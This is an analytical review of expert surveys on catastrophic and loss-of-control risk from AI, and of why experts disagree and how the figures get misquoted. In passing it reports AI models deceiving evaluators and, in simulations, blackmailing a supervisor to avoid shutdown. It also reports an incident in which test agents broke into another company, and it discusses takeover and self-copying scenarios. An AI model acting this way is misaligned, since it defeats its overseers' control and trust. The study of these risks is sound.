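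The experts needed at least two years' experience in AI risk or governance, or three substantial publications on it. Some joined through invitations or colleagues' recommendations, and others volunteered. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", over the five years to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

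On the first assumption, the experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm to 18 of the 24 risks. These figures are averages, not medians. They are far higher than the tournament's 0.35 per cent for 2030, mostly because the two sets of estimates define "catastrophic" differently. The experts' estimates covered any harm that caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, as well as harms not measured in deaths, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

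Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a "catastrophic" outcome at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. Losses from cybercrime could come close to the new threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025, and the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. Someone who expects very costly fraud but no deaths could therefore contribute to the study's "catastrophic" percentages.

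The list splits loss of control across three entries. One is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which Saeri and colleagues shorten to misalignment and which is close to disobedience. Another is "loss of human agency and autonomy". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines this as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control, so that people may end up disempowered. The third, "dangerous capabilities", is only partly about loss of control, because the harm may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure.

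The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Misalignment and loss of agency were not among them, but the top five scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so a risk could miss the list by a very small margin.

Misalignment ranks higher by chance of catastrophe alone. The experts put that chance at 9 per cent with practical efforts to reduce it, 8 points lower than without them. This implies a figure of about 17 per cent without such efforts, which is about the same as for competition (16.6 per cent) and higher than for false information (12.8), but lower than for dangerous capabilities (21.5) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0). The experts therefore seem to have thought misalignment more likely than false information to do little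 harm, but also more likely to be catastrophic.

The experts' written reasons differed widely on misalignment. Some expected that by 2030 leading models could work alone on tasks that would take a person a week or two, long enough to sustain an attack on critical infrastructure. Others argued that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from the human values it absorbs in training. Saeri and colleagues list misalignment among the risks the experts disagreed about most, and attribute the disagreement to the lack of a historical record on which to base estimates.

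When all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power with 23.5 per cent. Again, neither of the two risks closest to loss of control reached the top five. The severity ratings, by contrast, came only from experts who said they knew about the risk in question. Fewer than half said so for misalignment, and people who specialise in a risk may be especially worried about it.

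The response format probably raised the low estimates. Even assuming practical efforts to reduce the risks, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including "exposure to toxic content", at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Having to spread 100 points over five boxes may have pushed up the low estimates, as in the AI Impacts question with five outcomes. The ranking of the risks is therefore more informative than the percentages, although the estimates are close together.

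Adding the risks together would also be wrong. Eighteen chances of 10 per cent would total 180 per cent, which is impossible for a probability. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures at all, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

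### Polls of people who work on AI safety

The highest estimates come from people who work to prevent an AI disaster. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. They belonged to MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other research groups and funders. Forty-four replied.

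Bensinger asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical research on AI safety. The median answer was 20 per cent. When the cause was instead AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30 per cent and the mean 40. Few other survey questions specify this cause, but the question has no time limit and includes outcomes in which nobody dies.

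The answers depended heavily on where people worked. The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer had a median of 70 per cent on the second question, compared with 26 per cent at OpenAI. Leaving those five out lowers the overall mean only from 40 to 35 per cent, though, so MIRI's pessimism does not account for most of the result. (Some of the 17 people who gave no employer may also have worked there.)

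Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a similar survey the same year, with answers from August 2020. Their 75 respondents came from a wider range of organisations working on AI safety and governance. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 per cent at any time and 5 per cent within 50 years. The means were 23 and 12 per cent.

Clarke and his colleagues also wanted to know what respondents thought would actually happen, so they described several routes to catastrophe and asked how likely each was, supposing that a catastrophe had occurred:

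- A single superintelligent system with the wrong goals outmanoeuvres humanity.
- Many AI systems gradually gain influence, then stop cooperating when people can no longer stop them.
- Society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, such as profit or reported crime, and gradually loses the ability to steer towards what people really care about.
- AI leads to a devastating war.
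- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

Only the first two scenarios involve disobedience in the ordinary sense. The third involves dependence, much like Wiener's bottle factory on the scale of a whole society, and the last two could happen even if machines obeyed every order. Respondents disagreed widely about how likely each scenario was, most said they were very unsure, and many gave considerable weight to scenarios that were not on the list. Two specialists who both answer 10 per cent may therefore have quite different dangers in mind.

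Clarke's question covered misuse and every other route, while Bensinger's second question covered only machines that don't do what was intended. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the broader question had the lower median, 10 per cent compared with 30 per cent, but here the two questions went to different groups of people.

Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in Clarke's survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. Bensinger also let people write any number, while Clarke's respondents chose from a list that began at 0.0001 per cent and had fourteen options below 10 per cent but only two above 90. That list may have made low answers look normal. Bensinger's reputation may have attracted pessimists or led people to give higher answers. One person who took the earlier survey later recalled feeling odd about answering 65 per cent when he expected colleagues he respected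 to say 10.

The most recent poll comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of people who lead work on threats to human survival. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34. (Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote most of the report on the results, and the organisers checked it.)

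The question is not limited to AI. Most of the published comments concern AI, but one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and nine were 70 per cent or higher. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in expected dates account for only about 6 per cent of the variation.

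Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment means, so the 25 per cent figure combines answers to several questions about control. One put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still shaped the future after today's kind of human had gone. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own time even now.

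When the organisers asked where more effort should go, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more on people using AI to seize power. On balance, the group wanted slightly less on misaligned AI taking over. These answers reflect which problem respondents thought was neglected more than which they thought was likelier. But they do show that even people in this worried group often feared AI that obeys the wrong people.

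### Why safety specialists give high numbers

People who think a danger is large are more likely to choose a career working on it. Suppose that 10,000 computer scientists estimate the risk of an AI disaster. If 9,000 say 1 per cent and 1,000 say 30 per cent, the average is 3.9 per cent. If one in a thousand of the first group and one in twenty of the second then go into AI safety, the new field has 9 people who say 1 per cent and 50 who say 30 per cent. Their average is 25.6 per cent, more than six times that of the profession they came from, even though nobody in this example has learned anything or changed their mind.

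The choice of whom to invite can strengthen the effect. Critics of the summit survey complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had circulated essays promoting some of those ideas around the time of the poll. An organiser answered that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the essays, but accepted that a meeting about threats to survival attracts people with a certain outlook. People who worry mainly about the harm AI does today tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

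The specialists' agreement about the risk adds little evidence, because most people who disagreed went to work on something else. This selection does not show that the specialists are wrong. They have usually read more of the arguments than anyone else, and some became worried because of what they read. Selection can have the opposite effect among people who build AI, if those who think it might kill everyone choose another career.

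Asking different groups identical questions avoids some of these problems, and the 2022 tournament is still the best example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later study that deliberately recruited people who disagreed. The gap there was even wider, with one group putting the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the other at 0.12 per cent.

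### The estimates side by side

In the table below, only rows with the same letter can be compared directly. A dash, followed by the main reason, marks a row that cannot be compared with any other. The table includes the 2023 AI Impacts result as a reference point for published researchers.

| Group | Question | Horizon | Median | Comparable rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 12% | A |
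| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Same | By 2100 | 2.13% | A |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | AI reduces humanity to below 5,000 people | By 2100 | 3% | B |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Same | By 2100 | 0.38% | B |
| Experts, continuing panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, if progress is slow | By 2100 | 2% | C |
| Experts, continuing panel, 2026 | Same, if progress is rapid | By 2100 | 10% | C |
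| Risk experts, MIT study, 2025 | Misaligned AI causes over a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar harm | By 2030 | About 17% (mean) | – (low threshold, short horizon) |
| Safety specialists, Bensinger, 2021 | Future worth drastically less because AI does not do what its deployers intended | None | 30% | – (no deaths needed) |
| Safety and governance researchers, Clarke and others, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | None | 10% | D |
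| Same respondents | Same | 50 years | 5% | D |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% | – (any cause, not only AI) |
| Published AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% | – (wording and horizon) |

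## Studies of why experts disagree

*The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes some of the spread in experts' estimates to different time frames and definitions of "doom". These differences can't explain the gap between superforecasters and AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, because both groups answered identical questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the tournament's organisers gathered a smaller group in April and May 2023 to investigate the gap.

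### Two months of argument

The organisers recruited 22 people who already disagreed. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

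For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, argued on an online forum and held video calls with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other did, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found one gap in this understanding. When the sceptics summarised the case for worry, they left out the concerned participants' argument that human survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument has the same form, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Each side multiplies a string of probabilities and gets a small number, but for opposite outcomes, so their underlying disagreement is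 about which outcome to expect by default.

The organisers defined "existential catastrophe" as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Machines ruling a large and prosperous human population would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that did not meet this definition. The table gives each group's median answers.

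| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
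| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates of catastrophe and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, so the arguments themselves had even less effect than the table suggests. People often hold to their views in such exchanges. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked on joint studies with academic opponents, about 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

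### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions about the near future whose answers would change their estimates of catastrophe. They and the organisers came up with about 250. For each of the most promising, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen by 2030 and the chance of catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the chance of catastrophe if it did not, since the two chances of catastrophe, weighted by how likely the event is to happen or not, must average to the participant's current estimate.

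Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She sees a 35 per cent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would go up to 28 per cent if that happened. She should then drop to 15.7 per cent if it doesn't:

$$0.35 \times 28\% + 0.65 \times 15.7\% = 20\%$$

A question scores well on this method if both answers are reasonably likely and learning the answer would change a participant's view a lot. A question about an alarming event scores badly if she considers the event nearly impossible. The organisers also calculated how much closer, on average, learning the answer to each question would bring the views of a concerned participant and a sceptic.

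| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned / sceptics | Chance of catastrophe if it happens: concerned / sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
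| Experts accept a theoretical solution for making AI pursue the right goals | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

The question about evaluators in the top row was among the best for bringing the two sides together, but its answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If evaluators did find those abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise tenfold, but only to 1 per cent.

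For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. They may have been deferring to their peers, or sensibly guessing that trusted colleagues would change their minds only after seeing strong evidence. A theoretical solution would greatly relieve the concerned group but would not affect the sceptics at all, because they distrust long theoretical arguments. Economic growth is often discussed as a warning sign, but it mattered to neither group.

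Arithmetic is part of the reason the cruxes explain so little. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising that to 1 per cent, because a one-in-ten chance of 1 per cent already accounts for the whole 0.1 per cent. The organisers also didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together. The answers were unstable too. On a question about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 37 per cent when people spent ten minutes on it and 17 per cent when they spent about an hour on a similar version.

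### The next thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer on the thousand-year question in the first table. The bad outcomes in that question were extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics', but its estimate of a bad outcome within a thousand years was only a third higher.

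This comparison changes both the time allowed and the range of outcomes, so it can't show which change closed the gap. The change in time probably did more, because the groups' estimates for the deaths of 60 per cent of humanity before 2100 still differed by a factor of 32.

The last row of that table is the most relevant to control. The organisers asked when AI would dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. The median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics mostly disagreed with the others about when humans would lose their place, not whether they would, though some participants might not have minded this outcome. Nobody has a record of forecasting events four centuries away, and many participants said so. But someone who answered 0.1 per cent to the question about catastrophe may still expect humans to end up subordinate to AI.

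Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining gap to more general habits of thought. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Another commenter thought the concerned group relied on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain it. A critic replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even if necessary, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a bad sign.

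### Tools and agents

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined whether what experts had read could explain their disagreement. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Most participants were academics, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship on which he did the work.

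Field found that people who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own (37 per cent agreed) were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (43 per cent) and that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (35 per cent). He calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People with the opposite outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control (51 per cent) and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77 per cent).

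These correlations do not show that experts divide into two camps, just as a correlation between height and weight does not show that people divide into two types. The two views also overlap. If 77 per cent want researchers to be concerned and 43 per cent think the risks are overstated, at least 20 per cent must hold both views.

Field then asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it at least fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in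 that answer (a correlation of −0.23). The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it, 15 per cent (only three or four people) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites him as having shown that experts disagree partly because their exposure to safety ideas differs. A correlation cannot show this, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about the danger, and people who take jobs in AI safety learn its vocabulary at work.

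A handful of such people could produce the whole result. Field's averages fit a group of only seven or eight safety researchers. Suppose that among 80 other respondents, knowing a term has nothing to do with thinking the risks overstated. Now add seven safety researchers who score 2.5 points higher on familiarity and, roughly as in Field's data, 1.8 points lower on the statement that the risks are overstated. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point for familiarity and 1.2 for the statement, the correlation across all 87 is

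$$\frac{0.074 \times 2.5 \times (-1.8)}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.074 \times 2.5^2}\;\sqrt{1.2^2 + 0.074 \times 1.8^2}} \approx -0.21$$

where 0.074 is the share of safety researchers multiplied by the share of everyone else. That is close to what Field found, although in this example learning the term has changed nobody's mind.

Sceptics could use the same reasoning to argue that worry comes from not understanding how the systems work, since concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

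Field ran an experiment that could have shown a cause, randomly giving respondents one of four passages to read, including an extract from Bill Joy's essay and a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise may have been due to chance. Only 87 people finished, about 22 per passage, so he could have missed a modest effect. Respondents also read for only about five minutes, which is a poor substitute for knowing a subject.

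### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI between 2018 and 2026, and compared optimists with pessimists. On extinction, 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about present facts and 11 per cent about values. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the models had to infer premises that speakers left unstated. Still, the result fits Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that both sides cared about much the same things but expected different futures.

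Koçak and colleagues describe the main dispute as "design versus emergence". Optimists see AI as a product whose makers can foresee and control what it does, while pessimists see it as something whose abilities and failures surprise its makers.

### Whether people could switch it off

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), optimists argue that companies test and monitor their systems, that people fix problems as they appear, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world. This improves on the 2006 argument about the power plug by giving a reason why humans would keep control of the plug.

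David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with risks to society from AI, replies that people are handing decisions to AI anyway, including whom to kill in war. He argues that AI gains power as it runs more of the economy, and he worries that people will become dependent on it even if it never resists human control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy adds that a system able to rewrite itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, so switching off one copy might not stop it.

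In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI could still contain the agents, which supports the optimists. But the week's delay fits Wiener's warning about operators who do not know when to press the button.

### Whether it would have aims of its own

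Some of the optimists in the podcast study argue that AI lacks the drives that make animals dangerous, because it is designed by people rather than evolved. One of Field's respondents similarly wrote that language models understand a great deal but have no motives.

Nate Soares, president of MIRI, thinks AIs could destroy humanity without malice or animal drives. In a CNN story that Scripps News carried in September 2026, he made an instrumental convergence argument: escaped AIs with almost any goal would do better with more computers, and if they did not care about people, they would remake the world in ways that people could not survive.

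Some evidence suggests that systems can behave this way. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, mentions reports of models that tried to deceive evaluators or, in simulations, to blackmail a supervisor to avoid shutdown. These reports make it hard to argue that a tool would never resist, but they don't show that a model has lasting aims, because a test can supply both the goal and the threat to it. In the 2023 study, the median concerned participant gave a 65 per cent chance that researchers would publish at least four examples of such behaviour by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 14 per cent. In both groups, the median participant would not have changed their estimate of catastrophe if this happened. One concerned participant said such behaviour was not very difficult to demonstrate.

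### How fast capability grows

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, expects AI to advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. He says people have always developed countermeasures to new technology, and he expects many well-behaved AI systems to contain a bad one. For example, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

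Yampolskiy answers that there is no second chance after extinction. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more.

LeCun's historical examples are all dangers that humanity survived, so they cannot show what would happen with one it might not survive. Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee that no technology comes with, and the lack of one does not make disaster likely.

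Soares and others expect a sudden change once AI can improve itself without human help. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, says superintelligence is coming unless people deliberately stop it. The superforecasters' failure to foresee AI's progress in mathematics is a reason to doubt forecasts of slow progress, but it is not evidence that progress will become sudden or that people would be unable to respond.

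### Whether physical obstacles would stop it

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that a clever program could produce a plague. Making a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and he thinks a program would probably fail. If making a virus were easy, he argues, designing drugs would be easy too. He also notes that plans for chemical weapons are freely available online, but the weapons are not widely used because laws, police and controls on supplies stop people who try to build them.

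Larsen answers that an AI could trick a human into doing the laboratory work. Many researchers already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares imagines an AI using an automated laboratory, or robots that build factories and more robots, though no company has come close to building such robots.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a similar case about nuclear weapons. Engineers keep nuclear facilities off the public internet, and the Stuxnet worm reached those in Iran only on a USB drive. Her example also helps Larsen's argument, because it shows that a program can reach an isolated facility if a person carries it in.

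Xing's argument is strongest against predictions of extinction within a few years, which would require many difficult physical steps to succeed quickly. It is much weaker against predictions of a gradual loss of control, in which people build the factories and connect the machines themselves because it is profitable.

### Whether anyone can test the claim

Khlaaf's deeper objection is that scientific claims, unlike religious ones, must be open to disproof. Soares says the details of how AI would kill everyone hardly matter, because a superintelligence would find methods beyond human imagination. Xing calls this "handwaving", acceptable in conversation but not as a basis for law. He wants a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

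Critics are right that the final step of the argument can't be tested. If someone can dismiss any safeguard by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it, no engineer can ever show that a safeguard is good enough. But the earlier steps can be tested, and Rosenberg and colleagues tried to do this with their questions for 2030. The concerned group says it will worry less if systems grow more capable for years and evaluators never find one that can copy itself and evade shutdown.

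*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests that a single probability is often the wrong way to express this kind of doubt. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two others and three sides that nobody has seen, someone could say 1 in 6 when asked how confident she is of a star, and 4 in 6 when asked whether a star could come up. With AI, most of the sides are hidden. Khlaaf and Xing ask what the evidence establishes, while Soares and Larsen ask what it doesn't rule out, so part of their disagreement would remain even if they agreed on all the evidence.

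### Control by too few people

LeCun thinks the debate about runaway machines overlooks a greater danger. TVW quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will stand between people and all their information. The machines would be under human control, but only that of a few companies or governments. On the podcast he was more hopeful, and expected breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

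Aaron Scher of MIRI said on a TVW programme that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI safely. If he is right, spreading the technology raises the chance that somebody builds a system that escapes control. LeCun fears that restricting it to a few supervised companies would concentrate power. Someone who accepts both warnings would have to decide how many people should be allowed to build the most capable systems and who would enforce the limit.

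## How survey answers are used in arguments about catastrophic risk

In public debate, people usually reduce a survey answer to a single sentence, and they often change the outcome it described, the cause of that outcome or the number of respondents who gave the answer. Three widely repeated figures come from the AI Impacts surveys, and readers can trace how each one changed by checking the published questions.

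### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2022, 162 researchers gave AI Impacts their probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or disempowerment. According to Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, 81 of them answered 10 per cent or more. That is exactly half, so if one of them had answered 5 instead, it would have been a minority. (With 81 answers on each side, the median should fall between the two middle answers. AI Impacts either rounded its median of 10 per cent up or worked from a slightly different count.)

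In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari used the result in a New York Times article, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, written with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had put the chance of a fatal crash at 10 per cent. They then reported that, in a survey of over 700 leading academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems.

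The essay kept disempowerment but left out the question's reference to human inability to control AI. Another 149 respondents had answered a question about future AI advances in general, and their median was 5 per cent. Harari and colleagues therefore paired the higher median with the wording that had produced the lower one. They also gave the size of the whole survey, 738 people, as if everyone had answered this question. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that the organisers wrote to about 4,271 authors from two machine-learning conferences. Some of these authors were students, and the organisers did not seek out people behind the leading companies.

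Sundin quotes Harris's website as saying that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans "will go extinct from their inability to control AI". This wording restores the cause but omits disempowerment. The physicist Max Tegmark omitted both in Time magazine, where he wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. The survey was widely cited that spring. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations, five of them in the New York Times.

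Some critics of the statistic also made mistakes. The response rate was 17 per cent. Sundin puts it at 4 per cent for this question, because 162 is about 4 per cent of the people invited, but the organisers showed the question only to a random part of the sample. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, objected in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* that 81 people cannot stand for half of a profession with hundreds of thousands of members. But the size of the profession hardly affects the margin of error, which for a random sample of 162 is about eight percentage points whether the sample comes from 10,000 people or a million. The reliability of the result depends on who was on the list and who replied. The 2023 survey put the same question to four times as many people and again found about half at 10 per cent or more, so the statistic itself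 has held up.

The comparison with a plane is harder to judge. Sundin replies that there is no plane, because nobody knows how to build the AI in question, and that asking researchers about it now is like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. He is right that engineers base their estimates for a finished aircraft on tests that nobody can run on a machine that does not exist. But the Wright brothers' ignorance would not have made jumbo jets any safer. His objection is a reason to distrust the 10 per cent estimate, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

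The comparison also leaves out what the other half of the engineers (81 people) thought and whether anyone could fix the plane before take-off, both of which a passenger would want to know.

### "Will become uncontrollable"

In January 2024, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened with the claim that leading AI scientists saw a 5 per cent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The article was reporting on a survey AI Impacts had run in 2023.

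The 5 per cent figure was the median for two versions of the extinction question, neither of which mentions control. The version that does had a median of 10 per cent. Gizmodo thus did the reverse of the New York Times essay, attaching the lower figure to loss of control, which had drawn the higher one. It also left out disempowerment and presented a median as what scientists as a body believe. Later, the article mistakenly played down the danger by reporting that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, when 48 per cent of them had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

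Other outlets misreported other parts of the survey. IFLScience quoted the full question, including disempowerment, but called the median a mean. The means were 16.2 and 14.4 per cent, about three times the median. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* (2024) reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat. That majority, 58 per cent, had said 5 per cent *or more*, and many had said much more.

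### "Kills us all"

In November 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI cited AI Impacts on a public affairs programme. He said the median view among AI researchers was that there is "something like a 10% chance" that, as TVW quotes him, "this technology kills us all if we keep building it".

Scher did not say which survey he meant. It was probably the one published in December 2024, two months before he spoke, in which the median estimate for disaster from any cause was 10 per cent. He was more careful than most in describing the figure as an approximate median. He could have used the more alarming mean from the same survey, which was 18.3 per cent.

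Scher's wording still changes the question in two ways. "Kills us all" leaves out disempowerment, and "if we keep building it" adds a condition. Suppose a respondent gave 10 per cent, thought there was an 80 per cent chance that people would keep building, and saw no danger if they stopped. Her estimate if people kept building would be 12.5 per cent, so his version slightly understates her view. The condition also suggests that stopping would remove the danger, which AI Impacts did not ask about.

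| Version | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, inability-to-control version | Human inability to control AI | Extinction or disempowerment |
| Harari and colleagues, 2023 | Future AI systems | Extinction or disempowerment |
| Harris's website, 2023 | Human inability to control AI | Extinction |
| Tegmark in Time, 2023 | AI | Extinction |
| AI Impacts, any-cause version | Future AI advances | Extinction or disempowerment |
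| Gizmodo, 2024 | AI becoming uncontrollable | Extinction |
| Scher, 2026 | AI, if people keep building it | Everyone's death |

Disempowerment is the part of the outcome that people most often leave out when they cite the survey answers, although it concerns control most directly. A researcher may have answered 10 per cent while thinking of a future in which people live comfortably under machines they can no longer overrule. Nobody dies in that future, but Scher's wording includes her among those who expect AI to kill everyone.

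### Concern beyond a fringe

People who quote these figures often use them to make a modest point, that worry about AI extends beyond a few eccentrics. The surveys support this well, even with the changes in wording. Their respondents were published researchers, few of whom had a special interest in the subject, and the finding would hold even if there were considerable bias in who replied. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, thinks people should use them this way. In a comment reproduced by OODA Loop, she calls the "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" much more telling than the exact percentage.

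The same surveys contradict the claim that the field agrees. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. Sundin points out that of the 559 people who answered that question, 110 gave at least an even chance to an extremely good outcome, while only 50 gave one to an extremely bad outcome. A headline saying that twice as many researchers expected an extremely good outcome as an extremely bad one would have been about as accurate as the headlines that appeared, but it would not have shown that only a fringe was worried.

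El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, report that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and say that figures like these reflect growing concern. But the two percentages come from differently worded questions in one survey, so they can't show growth. Compared with the year before, the share had fallen from 48 to 38 per cent on the question about extremely bad outcomes and had stayed at about half on the question about human inability to control AI.

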